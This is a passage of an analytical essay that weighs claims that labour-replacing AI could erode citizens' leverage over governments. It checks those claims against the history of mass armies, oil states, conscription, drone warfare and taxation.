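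Drago and Laine's broadest historical claim comes from *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* by the historian Ian Morris. In their summary, farming societies almost all became hierarchical and patriarchal, whereas industrial states needed efficient markets, educated workers and wealthy consumers, and had to leave scientists and entrepreneurs reasonably free. This argument is about producers and consumers, so it would still stand if military service had never won anyone the vote. The Soviet Union is hard for it to explain, because that state educated its workers and fielded one of the largest armies in history, yet went about seventy years without a free national election. A defender of Morris can answer that the Soviet Union eventually lost out to freer rivals, but then the pressure came from competition between states. Soviet workers themselves had little leverage over their rulers while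 the Soviet Union existed.

Drago and Laine credit the Enlightenment and growing wealth as well as rulers' need for people, and they expect AI to increase wealth further. They argue that incentives have "the foundational influence on social structures in the long run". This is weaker than the claim that rulers conceded rights only because they needed people, and harder to test because Drago and Laine do not say how long the long run is.

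*The Intelligence Curse* offers one measurable warning sign, the sources of state revenue. By its figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplied about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while mining supplied about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By its account, the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like that of these three.

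The sign measures how far a government depends on ordinary taxpayers, not how it treats them. Norway and the Congo have similar figures but are governed very differently. Ireland got more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2022 from corporation tax, much of it paid by a few foreign multinationals, and remained a democracy. The sign could also miss the change it is meant to detect, because heavy taxes on AI company owners' dividends and capital gains would count as personal tax even if hardly anyone else paid it. The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages would be a better guide.

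Drago and Laine group their remedies under "avert", "diffuse" and "democratise". Under "avert", they want defences against AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. Under "diffuse", they want AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them and, later, AI systems that each work for one person and earn that person an income. Under "democratise", they want stronger democratic institutions, including campaign finance reform and perhaps a public fund that owns shares in automated companies. They concede that tools to keep people productive will not work forever.

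### Police who can refuse and elections that matter less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that a ruler decides to take rights away. The title refers to humans' step-by-step loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states need people to function. It suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, although the dependence is harder to notice because no state has ever been without it. The chapter on the state traces it through taxes, the security forces and the law.

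Their argument about taxes is close to Drago and Laine's. A government that depends on skilled workers for revenue has to keep them productive and relies on most of them paying taxes without being forced. If AI produces most of the revenue, the government loses less revenue by repressing citizens.

The argument about the security forces is that they can refuse to protect the government. A government cannot badly mistreat the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also disobey. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to put down the crowds joined them instead, and the Tsar fell within days. An AI force would not have relatives in the crowd to give it a reason to refuse. Better surveillance might also let the government stop a protest before it began.

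A government's need for obedience is a different mechanism from the one in the mass-army thesis. A government may need only a few thousand police officers, but it needs them to obey even if it never fights a war. In Andreski's terms, this concerns subordination rather than the military participation ratio. The history of franchise reforms therefore cannot settle whether this mechanism matters. Even if conscription never won anyone the vote, soldiers who refuse to shoot could still limit what a government does, and an army of machines would remove that limit.

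Law depends on people too, since legislators write it, judges interpret it, and officials decide how strictly to apply it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work. Laws could then become so complex that citizens need AI to understand their own rights, and no official would be able to make an exception.

Elections could continue through all of this, with no votes cancelled or laws broken, yet change very little. Suppose voters elect a party that promised to raise the basic pension. Ministers ask AI systems to draft the law. The same systems forecast the economy and collect the taxes, and they advise that the AI companies paying most of those taxes would move abroad if it passed. No official knows enough to challenge the forecast, so the party drops the plan. Pensioners protest, but the state doesn't need their work, so it loses nothing when they protest. Voters can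 remove the party at the next election, but its successor will get the same advice.

Pensioners are also an awkward case for the theory, because they do little paid work today but politicians still court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why politicians would ignore people who can vote them out. They argue that countries compete, so a government that gives up growth or military strength to please its voters falls behind, and that politicians are becoming less able to judge the information they get from AI. Both reasons are plausible, but neither comes from the history of how people won the vote.

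Kulveit and colleagues are also wary of taxing AI and sharing out the money. People who live on state payments can't pressure the government by withholding taxes, and the government can threaten to cut off their payments. Redistribution would therefore solve the economic problem but make people more dependent on the government. They propose limits on AI's role in important decisions, new ways to measure human influence, and faster and more representative democratic processes, but they say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping people's loss of influence.

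### What Tilly and Paglayan found

*Gradual Disempowerment* bases its account of the past mainly on two works. It cites one of them, the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), for the claim that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Tilly broadly supports this. He argued that European rulers who needed men and money for war had to bargain with their subjects, and that modern citizenship grew largely out of those bargains.

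But Tilly also described rulers who met the same need by force. In Russia, which had less commercial wealth to tax, the state let landlords tie peasants to the land in return for the landlords' service. War increased the state's need for people there and left most of them less free. Some scholars also doubt that war is why rulers demand more from their subjects. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* argues that leaders try to maximise their resources however much foreign competition they face.

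Another part of Tilly's book would have supported the AI argument better. He observed that many newer states outside Europe got weapons and money from foreign powers or commodity exports, so their rulers could build strong armies without first bargaining with their own people. Those states came close to having the kind of government Kulveit and colleagues fear AI will make possible, one that can pay for coercion without its citizens' help.

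Kulveit and colleagues' use of "Education or Indoctrination?" (2022), by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, is harder to defend. They cite it to support the claim that universal public education is a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, and she argued that they did so to teach obedience and prevent another rebellion. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, which she says explicitly was not a concession.

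Schools built to produce obedient subjects are poor evidence that people gained leverage because rulers needed them. Paglayan's work supports the narrower point that states have educated people for reasons of their own. AI could remove this motive for schooling too, if surveillance turned out to be a cheaper way to keep order.

Kulveit and colleagues also say that investment in education helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations. Both had conscript armies and faced a serious military threat throughout that period, yet they stayed under authoritarian rule until the late 1980s. If the need for soldiers helped produce democracy there, it took decades to do so.

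### Oil states instead of armies

Neither *The Intelligence Curse* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Andreski, and *The Intelligence Curse* does not mention Tilly either. Its closest link to the literature on war and the state is a footnote to an article by Miguel Centeno on war and taxation in nineteenth-century Latin America. Drago and Laine cite the article to support their claim that a government with oil revenue has no reason to tax its people.

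Drago and Laine rely on oil states far more than on armies. Their central chapter compares AI to oil at length, while their military history is limited to the passage on bronze and iron and a brief reference to Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality. Scheidel named four forces that had greatly reduced inequality in the past, including mass-mobilisation warfare. Drago and Laine cite him to show that governments seldom reduce inequality by choice. They do not add that a war fought by machines would not require mass mobilisation and so might not reduce inequality at all. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states less, mainly to illustrate their point about taxes, and give more space to soldiers and police.

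The case from oil does not depend on whether conscription won people the vote, and researchers can study oil states in detail because they exist today. But most oil states were not democracies when the oil money arrived, so they are better evidence of how a government behaves when it has never depended much on its people's taxes than of what happens when an established democracy stops depending on those taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it is the best-known case of a country where little went wrong.

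Writers who repeat the comparison sometimes oversimplify it. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to a passage that Drago and Laine quote. The paper calls on governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. By its own reasoning, though, a government funded by such a tax would need its citizens less.

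### Why democracies arose and why they lasted

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, deals directly with the gap between winning rights and keeping them. His literature review draws on political science, economics, international relations and security studies. He grouped existing explanations of democracy into clusters, looked at the evidence for each, and then used forecasts about AI to judge whether automation would strengthen or weaken the factors involved. He separated reasons why elites first shared power from advantages that helped democracies survive against autocracies.

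| | Factor | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Why democracies arose | Growth and greater equality made redistribution less frightening to elites | Growth continues, but wealth may become concentrated |
| | Rulers needed civilian armies and taxes to pay for wars | Drones reduce the need for soldiers |
| | Employers needed educated workers | Fewer people need advanced skills |
| Why democracies lasted | They tended to grow faster and perhaps to innovate more | AI does the innovating under any government |
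| | They tended to win wars | Machines do not need to be loyal or motivated |
| | They handled information better than central planners | AI lets a central authority process far more of it |

The advantages in the lower half of the table suggest a different danger from the loss of leverage. A democracy might decline because autocracies had caught up with it in wealth or military strength, even if its citizens kept all their rights and its rulers had no wish to take back power.

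Von Knebel concludes that rising inequality and the automation of work are the greatest threats, and that military automation contributes. But he adds that if autonomous weapons become cheap enough for ordinary groups to obtain, governments may again have reason to fear their citizens, as Orwell thought they did in the age of the rifle. Terrorists and criminals, however, would get the same weapons.

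His historical evidence is less independent than it looks, because part of the review relies on a magazine essay that makes the same argument about automation. He cites that essay, by Drutman and Mounk, for the claims that rulers needed large civilian armies to win wars and that employers came to depend on educated workers. For the claim that most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars, he cites Ticchi and Vindigni, whose list contains several wrong dates, and the stronger statistical work of Ingesson and colleagues. He does not report search terms or rules for choosing studies, so it is hard to tell what he left out.

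Von Knebel's treatment of revolution is the weakest part of his analysis. He concludes that elites' fear of removal was probably not the driving force behind modern democracy, mainly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But a crowd can frighten a government without owning guns, and evidence from revolutions abroad suggests that this fear did drive democratisation. He also chose to study transitions that rulers began or assisted, and left out revolutions. He acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data, that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalise, and that his findings may not apply in other settings.

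## Can democracy outlast the need for soldiers and workers?

Even if rulers first granted the vote because they needed soldiers and workers, later rulers may keep it for other reasons. Social scientists call it path dependence when an early decision makes alternatives much harder to adopt later. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives railways as an example. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between companies that had laid tracks of different widths. Once the country had built thousands of miles of track to the standard width, it had good reason to keep it, whatever the merits of the original decision.

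Voting rights can become hard to reverse in a similar way. Parties organise around a wide electorate, and voters use their votes to win pensions and schools, which they then defend. But this protects the vote only while rulers would lose something by abolishing it. If they would mainly lose people's work and taxes, AI could remove that deterrent too.

In a 1997 paper, Przeworski and his fellow political scientist Fernando Limongi used data from 1950 to 1990 and found that economic development did little to create democracies but greatly helped existing ones survive. During that period, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. That is encouraging if AI makes countries richer. However, the rich democracies they studied also depended on their people's work, so we can't tell from the data whether wealth would protect democracy without that dependence.

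### What happened when mass armies shrank

The great powers have already stopped relying on mass armies, which provides a partial test. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared the years when those countries were at war. They argue that transport limited the size of armies. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them.

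On average, great powers at war had 1.7 per cent of their population under arms in the nineteenth century and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth. The rate rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France became the first country to use railways extensively in a war. It fell by a similar amount after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became accurate enough to be useful to military planners.

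Onorato and colleagues found no clear rise after 1789, although historians often date the mass army to revolutionary France. The *levée en masse* of 1793 was a brief emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to a draft that let richer men pay for a substitute. Most of the great powers that adopted universal conscription did so only after railways had arrived.

The evidence for what caused the rise of mass armies is stronger than the evidence for what caused their decline. Countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and governments that expected war did not generally build more track, so war plans probably don't explain both. Onorato and colleagues could not rule out a similar problem for cruise missiles. Great powers also fought few wars after 1970, and nuclear weapons or changing attitudes to war may have contributed to the decline.

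Democracy spread after 1970, when it should have weakened if it had depended mainly on the need for soldiers. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted at least 30 countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990, which roughly doubled the number of democracies. Most of these countries were not great powers, so established democracies that gave up the draft are a closer test. Britain, the United States and Germany all stopped drafting people without taking away their right to vote. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011.

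Heavy taxes on the rich proved less durable. The top US income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain's top rate on earnings fell from 83 to 40 per cent between 1979 and 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* that supporters of high rates had lost their best argument because the state was no longer drafting the poor to fight. Competition between countries for investment may also explain the cuts. Whatever the cause, people lost some of what earlier voters had won, even though they kept the vote.

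Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, counted 2024 as the nineteenth consecutive year of decline in global freedom. Someone who thinks democracy depended on mass armies could cite this decline as evidence, but it began more than three decades after 1970, and the mass-army thesis does not explain such a long delay.

As mass armies shrank, states still needed workers and taxpayers, and came to rely on them more. Tax revenue in the average OECD country rose from about 25 per cent of GDP in 1965 to about 34 per cent in 2023. The decline of mass armies therefore counts against the idea that democracy depends on soldiers alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if governments stopped needing workers too.

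### Oil money and the fear of revolt

Oil states come closer to testing that, because some of them need very little tax from their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare two of them, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, in *From Rents to Welfare*. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat ruled from the 1970s until after 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Infant deaths are a subset of child deaths, so using the same measure for both countries would not narrow the gap.

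Oil money alone did not lead Oman's government to spend more on its people. In 1968 Sultan Said spent 75 per cent of his budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He believed that schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. When another group attacked the army in the north in 1970, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British backing. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973.

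Eibl and Hertog then tested the pattern on countries around the world. In oil states that faced a mass movement trying to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that faced no such threat. Separatist rebellions did not have this effect, which makes sense if rulers spend on welfare to win over people who might otherwise support a change of government.

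People can win concessions from a ruler who doesn't need their taxes if he fears them. Omanis gained schools and clinics this way, but very little political power. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers prefer welfare to political reform because they can afford welfare and it leaves them in control.

Eibl and Hertog's work also offers evidence on whether concessions last after a threat has passed. In Oman, Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet public health kept improving for decades. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting established benefits is risky because it gives opponents something to unite against. But the threat never disappeared completely. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs.

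### Democracies that found oil

For today's democracies, the more relevant cases are countries that were already democratic when they struck oil. Drago and Laine cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) as evidence that oil does not damage democracy in such countries. Masi and Ricciuti studied 12 developing countries after the year in which their oil discoveries peaked, comparing each country's democracy score with that of a "synthetic" version, a weighted mix of countries without large discoveries that had similar scores beforehand. On average, the oil countries were 8 per cent less democratic than their synthetic versions. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change.

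India and Colombia are only two cases, and neither country depended on oil. In the years before the peak, income from natural resources was about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia, compared with 40 per cent in the Republic of Congo. The Indian and Colombian governments still needed ordinary taxpayers, so these cases can't show that democracy survives when that need disappears.

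Norway is a better case, though Masi and Ricciuti did not include it. It had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. But its government still depends on its people. Since 2001 a budget rule has limited how much the government takes from the fund each year, so ordinary taxes pay for most public spending. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and the state needs many of them to run its schools and hospitals.

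Drago and Laine doubt that other countries could copy Norway, because few are as democratic or as well run. That is a good reason for pessimism about autocracies, but it matters less for a country such as Denmark or Canada, which would already have strong institutions when labour-replacing AI arrived, as Norway did when it found oil.

Drago and Laine are also sceptical about the other main escape, building an economy that needs people's skills. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this before demand for its oil falls, and they note that it has also begun to reform its treatment of women. Labour-replacing AI would rule out this escape because it could do the work in the new industries too. This objection is stronger than the one about Norway because it follows from the definition of labour-replacing AI.

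Some political scientists dispute the resource curse itself. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the link between oil and autocracy comes mostly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia left authoritarian rule around the end of the century. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

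If they are right, the comparison between AI and oil is less alarming than Drago and Laine think. But Mexico and Indonesia have large populations that farm, make things and pay taxes, whereas Gulf monarchies such as Qatar can pay for their governments almost entirely from oil and gas. So the Gulf is closer to what Drago and Laine fear, even if it is a poor guide to oil producers in general.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating welfare and political power as one outcome. Brock Smith (2013) found in *The Resource Curse Exorcised* that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but harmed democratic institutions. People in an economy run by AI might likewise live longer and more comfortably while having less say in government.

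### Three sources of leverage

These cases involve three sources of leverage. Rulers may need people's work, taxes or military service. People may be able to disrupt the country or overthrow the government. They may also have a legal right to vote. AI would affect each source differently.

Labour-replacing AI would most damage the leverage that comes from being needed. Workers lose leverage once an employer has a substitute, even if their work is essential. In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff. While AI cannot do some jobs, the people who do them could gain leverage, because everything else would depend on them. But they might be a small group of engineers or technicians with no particular reason to bargain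 for everyone else.

Even when nobody needs their work, people can cause disruption by blocking roads, rioting or joining a rebellion. Gabon, for example, depended largely on oil, but strikes and violent demonstrations in 1990 led President Omar Bongo to accept a multiparty constitution. The concession was limited, since Bongo stayed in office until he died in 2009.

Jedlička argues that predictions of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. He says they treat people as onlookers and describe only the processes that make matters worse, although workers have often organised against new technology. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. He uses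 "social singularity" to mean the possibility that people who expect very advanced AI will react in ways that change its course before it arrives.

Jedlička's examples support the claim that people will resist, but not that they will win. Britain sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that governments can suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. The surveillance and automated forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make suppression easier, and could also help a government or employer break a strike.

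Resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. In 2023 Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike of almost five months, when studios could not make most of their programmes without writers. Jedlička's emphasis on anticipation is useful because people who expect to lose leverage have a reason to use it while they still have it. They would also have to recognise the danger in time, which is hard when the change is gradual and their jobs still seem safe.

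An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but votes matter only if officials count them honestly and losers give up office. In a 1999 essay defending a minimal idea of democracy, Przeworski gave one reason losers might do so. If every man is about equally strong, an election roughly shows which side would win a civil war, so the losing side does better to accept the result than to fight. He added that this reasoning no longer holds once war becomes technical and professional, because the side with more voters may not be the stronger one.

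An army of machines would widen that gap between votes and force. But competing powerful groups might still prefer elections to fighting, and each would then have a reason to seek support from ordinary voters. This would protect the vote only while no single group controlled most of the AI or the weapons.

### Soldiers, drones and wages in 2026

European governments have recently wanted more soldiers. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and several countries have since brought back or extended compulsory service.

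| Country | Change |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | Brought back conscription in 2015 |
| Sweden | Decided in 2017 to resume call-ups, for women as well as men |
| Latvia | Brought back conscription in 2024 |
| Denmark | Made women subject to the draft lottery from July 2025 |
| Croatia | Introduced two months of compulsory training from 2026 |
| Germany | Required 18-year-old men to complete a questionnaire about service from 2026, but kept service voluntary |

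These are not mass armies. Sweden was training roughly 8,000 conscripts a year by the mid-2020s, less than 0.1 per cent of its population. Adult citizens of all six countries could already vote, so their governments could not offer the vote in return for service. Germany instead offered its volunteers about €2,600 a month before tax.

The war in Ukraine shows how far drones can replace soldiers. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade carried out an assault with only ground robots and aerial drones. Two months later the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Yet Ukraine still had about 880,000 people in its armed forces in January 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the population in the territory it controlled. It needed them to hold ground, move supplies, and fly and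 repair the drones.

Ukraine also had trouble finding enough soldiers. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in January 2026 its defence minister said that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million people were wanted for avoiding the draft. Drones had changed what soldiers did without removing the need for them. But that need did not guarantee a vote during the war, because martial law barred elections, including the presidential election due in 2024.

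Wages give some indication of how much economies still need workers. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output, down from about 58 per cent in 1970.

These figures do not show that AI caused the fall, because the share had already dropped to about 52 per cent in the early 2010s, long before today's AI systems existed. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker trade unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ relatively few people. AI may have added to the decline since then, but isolating its effect would require evidence from particular industries or companies.

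The share of income also doesn't measure how much the government depends on workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, although the income tax figure includes tax on investment profits as well as wages.
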